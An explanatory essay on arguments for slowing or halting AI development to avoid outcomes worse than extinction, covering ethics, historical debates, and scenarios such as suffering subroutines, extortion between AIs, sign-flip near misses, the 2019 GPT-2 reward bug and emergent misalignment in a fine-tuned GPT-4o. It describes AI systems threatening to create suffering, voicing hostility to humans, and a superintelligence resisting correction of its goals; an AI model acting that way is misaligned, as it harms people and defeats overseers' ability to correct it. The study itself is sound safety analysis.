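# Slowing or halting AI development to avoid outcomes worse than extinction

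## What is the argument for stopping AI to avoid the worst outcomes?

The argument for stopping AI to avoid the worst outcomes is that advanced artificial intelligence could bring about a future worse than human extinction, so people should slow or halt its development. The argument is part of the wider debate on existential risk, the risk of events that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, Vold and Harris (2021) note that extinction is the most cited example but that most definitions are broader. Some include suffering risks, or s-risks, which Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor (whom they quote) define by "severe suffering on an astronomical scale", vastly more than all the suffering on Earth so far. Such a future is the main example of a worst outcome.

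### Death by indifference, and something worse

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks. Whether one would be good for people depends on its goals. A Friendly AI is an advanced AI whose goals are good for humanity. The American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term, and in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) he explained it as meaning "benevolent". An Unfriendly AI is one whose goals conflict with human welfare, whether or not anyone intended that. Most people now say "aligned" and "misaligned" instead.

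Vold and Harris set out the usual reasoning for how people could end up with an Unfriendly AI, which they call the control problem argument. Someone could build an AI with a decisive advantage over human intelligence, and people might then be unable to control it. A system's capability puts no limit on what its goals can be (the orthogonality thesis), so an uncontrollable AI could have goals at odds with human values. Almost any goal also gives a capable system reason to pursue the same few subgoals, such as improving itself, and some of these are bad for people (the instrumental convergence thesis). Someone could therefore build an AI that threatens humanity's existence.

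The first step, runaway self-improvement, may not happen. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has speculated that a "wall of complexity" limits every kind of intelligence, and the philosopher David Chalmers has pointed out that an AI might not find further self-improvement worthwhile. Vold and Harris say that some recent versions of the argument don't depend on this step. A more important limitation here is that the argument concludes only that such an AI is possible, and Vold and Harris deliberately don't give a probability.

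The standard picture of what happens next is death by indifference. The economist Caplan (2016) quotes and answers a list of claims by Yudkowsky, one of which concerns a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It hates nobody. But human bodies contain atoms that it could turn into paperclips, so leaving people alive has a cost. (Caplan doubted he understood all the jargon on the list, but he agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".)

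The control problem argument explains why an AI might have no use for people and kill everyone, after which nobody would suffer. In a worst outcome, an AI keeps people alive in misery, creates other minds that can suffer, or runs such minds as a by-product of some other task. The control problem argument doesn't explain why an AI would have a use for beings who suffer. Candidate explanations include deliberate cruelty by whoever controls the AI and a near miss, in which the AI has almost the intended goals but one error makes the result worse than if its goals had nothing to do with people.

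### The five premises

Written out, the argument has five premises.

1. Advanced AI could bring about a worst outcome.
2. That outcome is worse than extinction.
3. Slowing or halting AI development makes it less likely.
4. The reduction in risk outweighs the costs.
5. The means of slowing or halting are permissible.

If all five premises hold, people should delay or halt AI development. A delay is a slowdown or temporary pause after which development continues, while a halt has no set end date and ends only if stated conditions are met. Someone could accept the premises for a two-year delay but reject them for a halt.

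Premise 4 is the one that needs numbers. The usual tool is expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Put extinction at 0, a good future at 1 and a worst outcome at $-k$. Suppose a policy lowers the probability of a worst outcome by $w$ and lowers the probability of a good future by $g$, because a civilization that gives up AI may also give up what AI could have done for it. The policy then raises expected value exactly when

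$$wk > g.$$

If the policy removes a one-in-a-thousand chance of a worst outcome but also removes a one-in-a-hundred chance of a good future, $k$ has to exceed 10. This leaves out what people alive today would lose. If the policy makes a good future *more* likely, as many supporters of a halt believe it would, then $g$ is negative and the inequality holds even with $k$ at zero. In that case the ordinary argument from extinction is enough without premise 2. The appeal to worst outcomes adds to the case only if stopping AI would make a good future less likely.

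The size of $k$ depends on moral theory. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of happiness minus suffering over everyone who ever lives. On that view, extinction is an enormous loss because it prevents all the happy lives that might have followed. If the misery of the worst outcome is about as great as the happiness of the good one, $k$ is about 1 and the policy in the example fails.

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of views that prioritize preventing suffering over creating happiness. These views make $k$ large, perhaps very large. The strictest of them, negative utilitarianism, counts only suffering, so a future full of happy people is worth no more than an empty one and the $g$ on the right-hand side drops out.

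A third group of views counts only people who exist now or will exist whatever anyone decides. On these views, extinction is bad because it kills the living, and people who are never born lose nothing. Taken strictly, these views also give no weight to the misery of minds that would exist only because somebody built the AI, so a worst outcome counts only insofar as it harms people who exist now or will exist regardless. Many philosophers find that hard to accept and make an exception for lives of pure suffering, which raises $k$ again.

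### The extreme conclusion

Some people, mostly in online forums, have argued that destroying civilization would be the surest way to stop AI, and therefore the best way to prevent the worst outcomes. They keep the first two premises of the argument for stopping AI unchanged and stretch the other three.

The argument starts from the claim that slowing AI helps and concludes that the most complete stop helps most. This assumes that a collapse (the loss of industrial civilization with some people surviving) would prevent dangerous AI permanently. If the survivors' descendants rebuild, the collapse will only have delayed it. The harms counted in premise 4 now include the deaths of a large share of everyone alive and probably the loss of the good future, so the conclusion requires either an enormous $k$ or a moral view that gives the good future no weight.

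Premise 5 is the hardest to defend. Most people could regard shared rules on AI development as a permissible means, but not mass killing by people whom nobody authorized. For somebody who thinks an act is permissible whenever it has the highest expected value, premise 5 follows from premise 4, and so does the extreme conclusion if destruction has the highest expected value. Anybody who thinks some acts are wrong whatever their expected value can accept the first four premises and support a halt without accepting the extreme conclusion. So the case for a halt doesn't commit its supporters to the case for destruction, though those who judge acts only by expected value have to show that destruction doesn't have the highest expected value.

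### The early debate, 1999–2000

The first arguments about stopping AI were about extinction, and they centred on whether suppressing a technology works at all. An early one took place on the mailing list of the Extropians. *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000) describes them as a California-centred group of transhumanists, people who hope to outgrow human limits through technology, and says they wanted all technology to advance as fast as possible. In 1999 a correspondent named Edwin Evans nevertheless suggested that governments might at least postpone a nanotechnology disaster by outlawing molecular assemblers, machines that would build things atom by atom.

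Yudkowsky (1999), who was nineteen and wanted AI soon, replied on 1 September in *Principle of Nonsuppression*. He set Evans's suggestion beside a passage from a "Transtopian" website, which said AI research should be watched with special care "and curbed if necessary". He warned that technologists who feared one another's inventions would be so busy with sabotage that something would kill them all. A ban, he argued, would also hand the work to hostile states, or to secret projects that no outsider could supervise or correct. He added that politicians who were frightened about nanotechnology would notice AI too. "Trying to suppress a dangerous technology only inflicts more damage", he wrote, quoting himself. He wondered whether Nonsuppression should become a principle for people who wanted superintelligence, but said he was "still running the numbers".

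The website's author, who posted as den Otter, called this defeatist the same day. In *Re: Principle of Nonsuppression*, den Otter (1999) offered nuclear weapons as a counterexample, arguing that humanity probably wouldn't be here without efforts to suppress their proliferation. He added that curbing AI need not involve government bans. Yudkowsky partly conceded the point. He said that suppressing the *creation* of a technology does harm, but that he was all for suppressing its *proliferation*. He thought that the first company to achieve nanotechnology should immediately conquer the world to keep anyone else from getting it.

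den Otter thought the distinction useless in practice. AI and nanotechnology are much harder to contain than bombs, so the best way to prevent their spread is to hold them back as long as possible and buy time for mankind. He proposed to start by talking individual scientists out of dangerous research. On proliferation he had the better of the exchange. But nonproliferation began after the bomb existed, so his example doesn't show that anyone can prevent an invention in the first place, and a halt on AI would have to do that.

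A third correspondent, Mark (1999), was alarmed by both of them. He worked for a chip designer and thought their picture of overnight technological upheaval was absurd. He accused Yudkowsky of being so scared of a nanotechnology war that he was willing to destroy the Earth in one to prevent it. Yudkowsky replied that whoever gets nanotechnology first has a responsibility to stop its spread "by any means necessary". The extreme conclusion has the same structure: a looming catastrophe is bad enough to outweigh anything, so another catastrophe is acceptable to prevent it.

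The extreme conclusion came up in passing the following March. *Otter vs. Yudkowsky* (Yudkowsky, 2000) quotes a message in which den Otter dismissed the idea of stopping progress, saying it was impossible "unless you nuke everything to hell" and undesirable anyway, since everyone would still die of natural causes. A few days later, *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky* (den Otter, 2000) explained his own plan, which was to reason with leading AI scientists and their funders, and to turn to coercion if that failed. He did not say what the coercion would involve, which suggests that nobody in this debate had worked out premise 5.

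Yudkowsky's fullest case against suppression is in *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000). Besides the arguments from mutual sabotage, rogue states and spreading panic, he argued on ethical grounds that people cannot trust themselves to know which technologies the future needs, and that the end does not justify the means because so often the end is never achieved. (The same reasoning applies at least as strongly to conquering the world.) He also opposed delay, arguing that someone will eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that a superintelligence can at least have a conscience. Waiting, he thought, would leave humanity with the same options while people then alive, including his four grandparents, died of old age. He even thought that a superintelligence certain to exterminate humanity might still be a goal worth sharing, because dying in the creation of something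 better seemed less pointless than dying of old age or war.

The best-known argument for stopping is *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), published in *Wired* in April 2000. Joy was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems and did not oppose technology in general. He worried that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could produce things that copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a self-replicating machine can get out of control, and a small group with the right knowledge might be enough to start it. He considered escape into space, which would leave most people behind, and defensive shields, which he judged at least as dangerous as the technologies they were meant to stop. The remaining option was "relinquishment", or limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

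Joy's model was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons, along with the 1972 and 1993 treaties that banned biological and chemical weapons. This is closer than den Otter's example to what a halt on AI would require, because it includes giving up development. Joy recognised that the model fell short because governments had run the weapons programmes, whereas companies were developing the new technologies for profit, and civilian work would be hard to tell from military work. Verification would therefore need inspections on an unprecedented scale, which would reduce privacy and expose trade secrets. Scientists would also need a code of conduct that required them to blow the whistle even if doing so caused them great personal harm. Joy thought this would be difficult but not impossible.

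Joy also mentioned briefly that estimates of extinction risk omit "many horrid outcomes that lie short of extinction". He did not mean outcomes worse than extinction, so his case doesn't rely on premise 2, but it does rely on premise 5, at least implicitly. His thinking was partly prompted by a passage on dependence on machines by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy found some merit in the reasoning but called the killings murderous and criminally insane.

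Technologists quickly replied to Joy. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), published on the Extropians' website, called relinquishment unrealistic. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first made Joy worry, argued in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that the technologies were coming regardless and that the proper response was ethical guidelines and responsible oversight.

### Yudkowsky's reversal

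Yudkowsky later changed sides. In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalls growing up on books in which scientists and engineers were the good guys and regulators would have outlawed the car to save the saddle industry. He came to the subject "allergized" to any talk of technology having risks as well as benefits. Haste had also looked safe to him because he believed a superintelligence would be super-ethical. *The Singularitarian Principles* mentions a time when he was sure of this, and even there he still rated it "probably true". Under the orthogonality thesis, by contrast, a mind can be brilliant and want nothing but paperclips. Once he accepted this, building superintelligence quickly no longer looked like the safe course.

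In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes looking back in late 2002 at the AI proposals he had written in 1997 and realizing that he had to stop and say "I'm not ready." At that point he was halting only his own plans. Shane Legg warned in a comment on the post that a project that solved Friendliness first would probably lose the race. Yudkowsky replied that other AI researchers wanted to go ahead without understanding even the basic problems he had already worked out, and that these problems looked to him like "automatic killers".

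In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month moratorium on training more powerful AI systems. Business Insider counted 1,125 signatories, including Elon Musk, and reported that Yudkowsky had declined to sign because the letter didn't go far enough. His own article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023), said "We are not ready" and called for a worldwide stop that nuclear-armed states would back even at some risk of nuclear exchange. He warned of death, including that of the policymakers' own children, rather than a future of endless suffering.

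## Which AI outcomes could be worse than extinction, and how likely are they?

A future can contain a vast amount of suffering and still not be worse than extinction. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) defines s-risks and distinguishes several grades of suffering outcome. In an astronomical suffering outcome, only a fraction of the population lives in hellish conditions, but the population is so large that this fraction suffers more than everyone in Earth's history put together. In a net suffering outcome, people with mostly unhappy lives outnumber people with mostly happy ones at some point in time. In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, they outnumber them among everyone who will ever live.

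By one published estimate, a single star could support $10^{25}$ minds. If one in a million of them were miserable, there would be $10^{19}$ miserable minds, or very roughly a hundred million for every human who has ever lived. That easily meets the definition of an s-risk. A total utilitarian would still much prefer it to extinction if the other minds were happy, while a negative utilitarian would prefer the empty universe. Sotala and Gloor think classical utilitarians might accept either of the milder grades if it led to more happiness later, but would always want to avoid the pan-generational one. So an argument that s-risks are likely doesn't show that outcomes worse than extinction are likely, because whether an s-risk is worse than extinction depends on its grade and on the moral view.

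### Suffering as a by-product

An AI could produce suffering without caring about it. Suppose an Unfriendly AI has killed everyone and is turning a galaxy into paperclips. It needs workers, and it will build whatever kind works best. Pain evolved in animals because it steers behaviour, and Sotala and Gloor suggest that it may be the simplest way to do so. If so, the AI might build robots or software agents that feel pain. Sotala and Gloor call these workers suffering subroutines.

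These workers would not necessarily feel pleasure too. According to one psychological theory, fear and disgust trigger specific, useful reactions, while joy makes a creature play and explore, which builds skills and friendships for later. An AI that wanted to stay in control would benefit from workers that flinch from damage, but would gain little from their ability to form friendships.

To predict how people or aliens behave, the AI could also run simulations so detailed that the simulated beings are conscious, then delete them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this mind crime. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives the example of a civilization that simulates the evolution of life on other planets. An accurate simulation would include many generations of animals that starve or get eaten. Editing out the pain would take effort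 and make the results less accurate.

An AI that many people would call Friendly could also create minds that suffer. If its designers taught it to care only about humans, it would be indifferent to every other mind it made. An AI that cared about more than humans might be no better if it put speed first. Bostrom has estimated that each second of delay in colonizing space loses $10^{14}$ potential lives. A classical utilitarian AI that took this literally might send out colonizing robots that suffer, because designing painless ones would take too long. Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, compares this behaviour to the recklessness of a paperclip maximizer.

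Leighton and Veldran (2026), in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, put most weight on this possibility, which they call uncontrolled AI aligned with flawed values. An AI faithful to present-day practice might, for instance, scale up factory farming. (Their full list of AI-driven suffering is very broad. It also has unemployment and addictive products on it, which are bad but nowhere near worse than extinction.)

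Factory farming is the main precedent for suffering as a by-product. Farmers mostly don't want animals to suffer, but by 2020 the world was killing about 70 billion land animals a year for cheap meat. The effective altruism writer Ben West draws a more hopeful lesson from the same history. He argues that people are "not evil, just lazy", so they will switch to meat grown from cells once it is cheaper than keeping animals, much as machines reduced the demand for slaves. Efficiency removes suffering only if the most efficient method is also painless, and Sotala and Gloor report that West himself doesn't consider his argument conclusive.

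It's controversial whether digital minds can suffer at all. If they can, the amount of suffering an AI might create depends on how simple a program can be and still suffer. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, few subroutines will have one, and an AI could easily avoid building them. If very simple algorithms can suffer, an AI indifferent to suffering would create enormous numbers of sufferers by accident. Anyone confident that software can't feel anything can dismiss most of this risk, except for biological cases such as animals that somebody introduces to other planets.

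### Cruelty by whoever controls the AI

Deliberately causing an outcome worse than extinction would require an AI that does what its controller wants and a controller who wants somebody to suffer. Sadistic rulers have existed before, but they and their victims eventually died. Advanced technology could keep victims alive indefinitely or create new ones as software, and an AI with stable goals could keep enforcing a ruler's wishes after the ruler died.

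Outright sadism is rare, though perhaps less so among the powerful. Psychologists have found that it tends to occur alongside narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. DiGiovanni infers that people who want to cause suffering may be unusually good at manipulating others and unusually keen on power.

Retribution is a much more common motive. Many people who would never torture at random think that wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than is needed to deter or reform them. Gloor gives the example of religious fundamentalists who build an AI to punish sinners. In some theologies, eternal torment for most of humanity is considered just, and a sufficiently powerful AI could inflict something close to it.

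Even a generous division of the universe could go wrong. Sotala and Gloor imagine developers who instruct the first superintelligence to give every living person a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. With eight billion owners, some would certainly use theirs for cruelty. Others might fill theirs with games like today's, in which players kill thousands of computer-controlled characters, but with characters that could feel it. Whether this would be worse than extinction depends on how many of the other galaxies turned out well.

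This route requires solving the technical problem of control, at least well enough for the AI to obey somebody. The control problem argument is about people losing control of an AI, so work that answers it doesn't help here. DiGiovanni acknowledges that progress on alignment could put a malevolent person in charge of a very powerful tool.

### Threats and conflict between AI systems

Suppose two AIs control comparable resources and have incompatible goals. One is Friendly, so it cares whether people suffer. The other is indifferent to suffering, but it can work out that threatening to create millions of suffering minds might make its rival concede. If the rival refuses, the indifferent AI may carry out the threat to make its future threats credible, causing suffering that neither AI wanted for its own sake.

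Very intelligent AIs could fight each other even though they ought to see that both sides would do better to settle beforehand. States fight wars despite having the same reason to settle. The political scientist James Fearon explained this partly by private information (each side knows its own strength and has a reason to bluff about it) and partly by commitment problems (neither side can guarantee that it will honour a deal once it has the upper hand). DiGiovanni argues that these explanations would apply to superhuman AIs insofar as they are rational players in the same sort of game. He adds that training might select for spite or vengefulness, since a reputation for hurting those who cross you can be useful.

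The weak point is the analogy between AIs and governments. AIs might be far better at proving their intentions, for instance by letting each other inspect their code, and most conflicts would then end in a deal. But the same ability would let them prove that they will carry out their threats. Nobody has good evidence on which effect would be larger. The Center on Long-Term Risk works on this question under the name Cooperative AI, which studies why AI systems would fail to cooperate and how to build ones that succeed.

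Extortion works only if it threatens something the victim cares about. A paperclip maximizer would ignore a threat to torture people, so an extorter would have to threaten its paperclips instead. Giving an AI humane goals therefore lets its enemies extort it by threatening people. Sotala and Gloor see this problem in one of their own proposals, a simple fallback goal for an AI to adopt if its main goals fail a safety check. If the fallback were "reduce suffering", rival AIs would have a reason to create suffering as leverage.

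### The near miss

In a near miss, bringing an AI's goals closer to the intended ones makes the result worse. Brian Tomasik, a writer on suffering-focused ethics, describes two versions in an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering.

He calls one scenario SignFlip. In this scenario, humanity has a single utility function $V$, a formula that scores every possible future by how good it is, and engineers put a perfect copy of it into an AI. Then an error reverses the sign, and the AI maximizes $-V$. It has a precise description of everything people value and steers towards the future with the lowest possible score. If the engineers had given it a formula that rewards paperclips instead, the same error would have produced an AI that avoids paperclips.

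In the other version, MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but it gets their minds slightly wrong, and they have something like severe depression or schizophrenia. Tomasik expects far less suffering per mind than in SignFlip because the AI isn't trying to cause it, but the AI has been told to make as many minds as possible.

Near misses happen between people too. In 2016 an aide to John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, asked the campaign's IT staff about a suspicious email that told Podesta to change his password. One of them, Charles Delavan, replied that it was "a legitimate email". He later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". Tomasik points out that a gibberish reply would have done no harm.

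Sotala and Gloor, following Bostrom, also discuss "flawed realization". An AI that learns human values from what people have said and done might give too much weight to the wrong ones. In Victorian London, some opponents of anaesthesia in childbirth argued that it could cause improper dreams, which they thought mattered more than the mother's pain. An AI that learned from such people could build a future that respects many human values but is full of avoidable suffering.

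For somebody whose main concern is suffering, the arithmetic of SignFlip is awkward. Let $M$ be the most suffering that anybody could create in the reachable universe, and suppose that by default the future will contain only a millionth of that. An AI that opposes suffering can then prevent at most $10^{-6}M$. If the sign flips, with probability $p$, the AI creates $M$. Giving an AI this goal therefore increases expected suffering when, roughly,

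$$pM > 10^{-6}M,$$

that is, when $p$ is above one in a million. The millionth is Tomasik's illustration, not an estimate, and he calls the calculation simplistic. He suspects that concern about suffering does more good than harm, though he is less sure about writing it explicitly into an AI.

Tomasik also compares near-miss risk to the Laffer curve, on which tax revenue is zero at tax rates of both 0% and 100%. Near misses hardly ever happen without alignment research, because AIs then have goals unrelated to people, and they don't happen with perfect alignment either. The risk peaks somewhere in between, and nobody knows which side of the peak the world is on. This affects whether extra time would help, since people would presumably spend some of it on alignment research. But the curve leaves out every other source of suffering. A slightly misaligned AI might at least avoid creating the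 most extreme agony, whereas nothing in a paperclip maximizer's goals would stop it from simulating such agony. Tomasik says he doesn't know enough to have a firm opinion on which is worse overall.

In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, a 2017 page on the AI alignment site Arbital, Yudkowsky uses the same example to support a design rule. He uses "hyperexistential risk" to mean the risk of an AI producing an outcome worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. An AI that optimizes $V$ is a very small change away from one that optimizes $-V$, so he advises against building any AI that close to producing such an outcome.

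He considers adding a term $W$ to the AI's goals so that it regards some harmless event, such as a certain string of characters being written on a piece of paper, as the worst possible outcome. If the sign of its goals flipped, the AI would then cover the universe with pieces of paper, which is no worse than paperclips, and an extortionist would threaten it with paper too. But a capable AI would notice that the only reason anyone might cause this event is that its own goals forbid it, so it would leave $W$ out when it designed its successor. He thinks the deeper solution is never to give an early AI a full account of human values, especially of what people dread more than death. The AI would work on limited tasks and avoid side effects in general, and people who label examples for it would put death and everything worse than death under the same "bad" label. Flipping the sign would then not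 lead the AI to anything worse than paperclips, because it wouldn't have the information to find it.

If this works, it reduces near-miss risk without anyone having to stop building AI. But it's hard to reconcile with how companies now build AI, because a language model trained on a huge amount of human writing learns a lot about what people dread, even if nobody labelled it.

In *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, an online discussion, one commenter puts the probability of a sign flip getting through near zero. The commenter argues that the AI would need a correct description of what people want and would have to be good at optimizing it, so everything about it would have to be nearly perfect except for one bit. If anything else were wrong, the AI would just use people as fuel and building material. The commenter adds that engineers know about this kind of mistake and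 can check for it, but someone replied that it had already happened.

### The sign error of 2019

The reply referred to an accident at OpenAI. In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), Daniel Ziegler and his colleagues describe training a language model with 774 million parameters to write in styles that people liked. Paid labellers looked at four samples of text and picked the best. From these choices the researchers trained a reward model, which predicts how much people would like a piece of text, and then trained GPT-2 to score highly on it. They also subtracted a penalty for drifting too far from the original GPT-2, so that the model wouldn't find some meaningless string that happened to get a high score. In symbols, the training maximized

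$$r - \beta\,\mathrm{KL},$$

where $r$ is the predicted rating, $\mathrm{KL}$ measures the drift and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty.

While tidying up the code, somebody introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually produce gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so training presumably maximized $-r - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$. This pushed the model towards the worst-rated text that was still fluent English. Labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and only found out when training had finished. They suggested giving labellers a way to stop training, like the cord that Toyota workers pull to stop an assembly line.

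OpenAI called the bug remarkable because the output was "not gibberish but maximally bad", which answers part of the commenter's argument. The rest of the system did have to work for this to happen, but a competent team had already spent months making it work. A second error also cancelled out the side effect that would have made the first one harmless.

The GPT-2 bug is weak evidence of how often such a bug would survive in a superintelligence. The stakes were low, nobody was checking overnight, and the fix was easy, partly because GPT-2 couldn't resist it. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, a superintelligence with a reversed goal would try to keep that goal, so developers would have to test for such bugs before the system could resist a fix.

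More recent work on emergent misalignment shows a looser kind of reversal. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model, on examples in which an assistant writes insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave malicious answers to some unrelated questions, saying for example that AIs should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, about a fifth of its answers were malicious. The effect went away when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

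This makes it more plausible that a small change in training can turn a helpful system hostile, without anybody flipping a sign in a formula. It isn't evidence that such a system would aim for the worst possible future. The model gave hostile answers some of the time but didn't pursue a steady goal of causing suffering, and most of what it said would fit just as well with an AI with the goal of gaining power or killing everyone.

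### What a superintelligence could prevent

Sotala and Gloor also argue that some futures full of suffering could come about without a superintelligence in charge. One of Bostrom's examples is an economy of uploaded minds, software copies of human brains that work all the time. If anxious or miserable uploads were more productive than contented ones, employers who used contented ones would go out of business. No single participant would want this outcome or be able to stop it. The economist Robin Hanson expects such uploads to be mostly happy, but Sotala and Gloor reply that his forecast depends on happy uploads also being the productive ones.

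A superintelligence could end this kind of competition by becoming a singleton, a single decision-maker at the top of the world order. With the right values, it could also stop private cruelty. DiGiovanni adds suffering that no civilization causes. Other planets may have animals that live and die as wild animals do here, and only a civilization with advanced technology could help them. (It could also make things worse, by spreading wildlife to planets that had none.)

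An aligned superintelligence would lower some of the risks that an unaligned one raises. For this reason, Sotala and Gloor recommend general alignment research, fail-safe measures and research on suffering itself, rather than an end to AI. DiGiovanni, a later colleague of theirs, thinks alignment work is unlikely to reliably reduce s-risks, because it may help malevolent users and make near misses more likely.

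### Probability estimates

Nobody appears to have published a systematic estimate of how likely a worst outcome is. The few existing judgments are in words rather than numbers, and they disagree widely. Sotala and Gloor claim that s-risks have a "comparable severity and probability" to risks of extinction. They support this with a list of ways s-risks could happen, which shows that s-risks are possible but not that they are as likely as extinction. DiGiovanni, who also wants people to work on s-risks, writes that the worst ones seem much less likely than extinction. Both statements can be true, since the worst s-risks are only a subset of all s-risks. DiGiovanni's is more relevant to premise 1.

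If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* reprints a more direct answer that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave in 2011. Asked for the probability that badly made AI would lead to human extinction or human suffering, Legg said maybe 5%, maybe 50%, and that nobody had a good estimate. But he thought prolonged suffering was "quite unlikely", because a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would do it efficiently. This is one expert's offhand opinion from fifteen years ago, and it covers only human suffering.

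Surveys of AI researchers don't help much in estimating the risk of suffering worse than extinction, because they group extinction with other disasters. In a 2022 survey of 738 people who had attended two leading AI conferences, 48% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome that was "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". A later survey by AI Impacts, a research group, asked about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and half of the respondents said 5% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who refused to take part because he thought many questions assumed the outlook of AI doomers.

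Individual forecasts have the same gap. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who invented the human-feedback training method that OpenAI used on GPT-2, estimated a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI and a 46% chance that humanity has irreversibly messed up its future by then. The difference allows for ruined futures in which most people survive, but he didn't say how many of these contain mass suffering. Vold and Harris warn that speculation about unprecedented events is "subjective and not empirically verifiable". Their warning applies more strongly to outcomes worse than extinction than to extinction itself, because estimating their likelihood also depends on unsolved questions about consciousness.

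### Few goals need anyone to suffer

The sceptics' best argument is that very few of the goals an AI could have are about people at all. The rest lead to death by indifference, as with the paperclip maximizer. An AI would keep people alive in misery only if its goal specifically involved misery, and such goals are a tiny fraction of the total. Yudkowsky himself calls hyperexistential catastrophe "a much smaller target" than ordinary extinction. In addition, almost everybody who tries to shape the future is trying to make it good, rather than to cause as much suffering as possible.

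Sotala and Gloor report that Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future, has extended this to the universe as a whole. Some future civilizations might devote matter to producing as much pleasure as possible, and others to producing suffering. If both take the same resources, even a slight bias towards benevolence would result in more happiness than suffering in total. The argument fails if a single uncompassionate AI controls everything and never produces the pleasure. It's also compatible with an enormous amount of suffering, which is enough for a negative utilitarian to consider the outcome worse than extinction.

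One reply to the small-target argument is that developers don't pick an AI's goals at random. They are trying to build systems that understand people and respond to what they want, so the resulting goals will disproportionately be close to human values, where the near misses are. The commenter who dismissed sign flips made the related point that no mind is closer in design to one that tortures humans than another human mind. If the AI obeys a person, the risk depends on how many people would abuse that power, and history doesn't suggest that almost none would. And for threats to arise, an AI only has to find suffering useful in a dispute.

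The other reply is that the sceptics are considering only the suffering of humans kept alive. Legg's efficient machine would leave no humans to suffer, but it might then run a galaxy's worth of simulations and worker minds. In that case, extinction and a worst outcome would both happen. How likely this is depends on how many paperclip-like AIs would build minds that can suffer. The small size of the target doesn't affect that likelihood, because the AI isn't aiming at suffering. So the sceptics have a strong case against sign flips and torture for its own sake, but a much weaker one against suffering as a by-product.

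## How much delay can the risk of a worst outcome justify?

The answer depends on how bad a worst outcome would be, how much each year of waiting lowers its probability, and what each year costs. An example with invented numbers shows how these interact. Give a good future a value of +100, extinction 0 and a worst outcome −1,000. A lasting halt, in which humanity survives but never gets what advanced AI could have offered, is worth +20. Developers can build advanced AI now, or they can build it after a delay that improves the odds. (Whether a delay really would improve them is a separate question.)

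| Option | Chance of good future | Chance of extinction | Chance of worst outcome | Expected value with worst outcome at −1,000 | Expected value with worst outcome at −10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 40 | −50 |
| Build after a delay | 0.60 | 0.395 | 0.005 | 55 | 10 |
| Lasting halt | none | none | none | 20 | 20 |

For building now, the sum is

$$0.50\times100+0.49\times0+0.01\times(-1000)=40.$$

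The delay scores 15 points more, before subtracting the downsides of waiting. If each year of waiting lowered the score by one point, a delay of up to 15 years would be worth it. Ten of the 15 points come from the better chance of a good future and five from the lower risk of a worst outcome, so most of the case for this delay is the usual argument about extinction.

With the worst outcome at −10,000, the delay scores 60 points more than building now, which scores below extinction, but the lasting halt scores higher than both. The probabilities are the same as before, but the half-percent chance of a worst outcome that remains after the delay now subtracts 50 points instead of 5, while the halt carries no such risk. If the worst outcome is worth $-W$, the delay scores $60-0.005W$, so the halt scores higher once $W$ exceeds 8,000, which is 80 times as bad as the good future is good. A figure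 that high is easily compatible with suffering-focused views.

The ranking also depends on unknown probabilities. With the worst outcome at −10,000 and the chance of a good future still at 0.60, the halt beats the delay once the remaining risk exceeds 0.4%. Existing judgments about worst outcomes range from "quite unlikely" to about as probable as extinction, so nobody can tell 0.3% from 0.5%. The halt's value of +20 also assumes that the halt lasts. If there were an even chance that it broke down and somebody then built AI at today's odds, it would be worth −15, less than the delay.

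### What a delay costs

About 170,000 people die every day, according to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). That is 62 million a year, many of them from diseases that AI-driven medicine might one day cure. New treatments take years to get through trials and reach everybody, but this hardly reduces the harm of a delay, because delaying AI by a year pushes the whole process back by a year.

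Two other things do reduce the expected loss. The cures arrive only if AI goes well, so if there's an even chance that it kills everyone, the expected loss is at most half of 62 million. Even during a halt on superintelligence, researchers would find some of the cures, perhaps with narrower AI systems that the halt needn't cover.

Lost economic growth seems to matter less than lost lives. Bostrom cites a 2024 model by the economist Charles Jones, in which a society decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth loses value to people who are already rich. If the AI also lowers death rates, the society can rationally accept much more risk.

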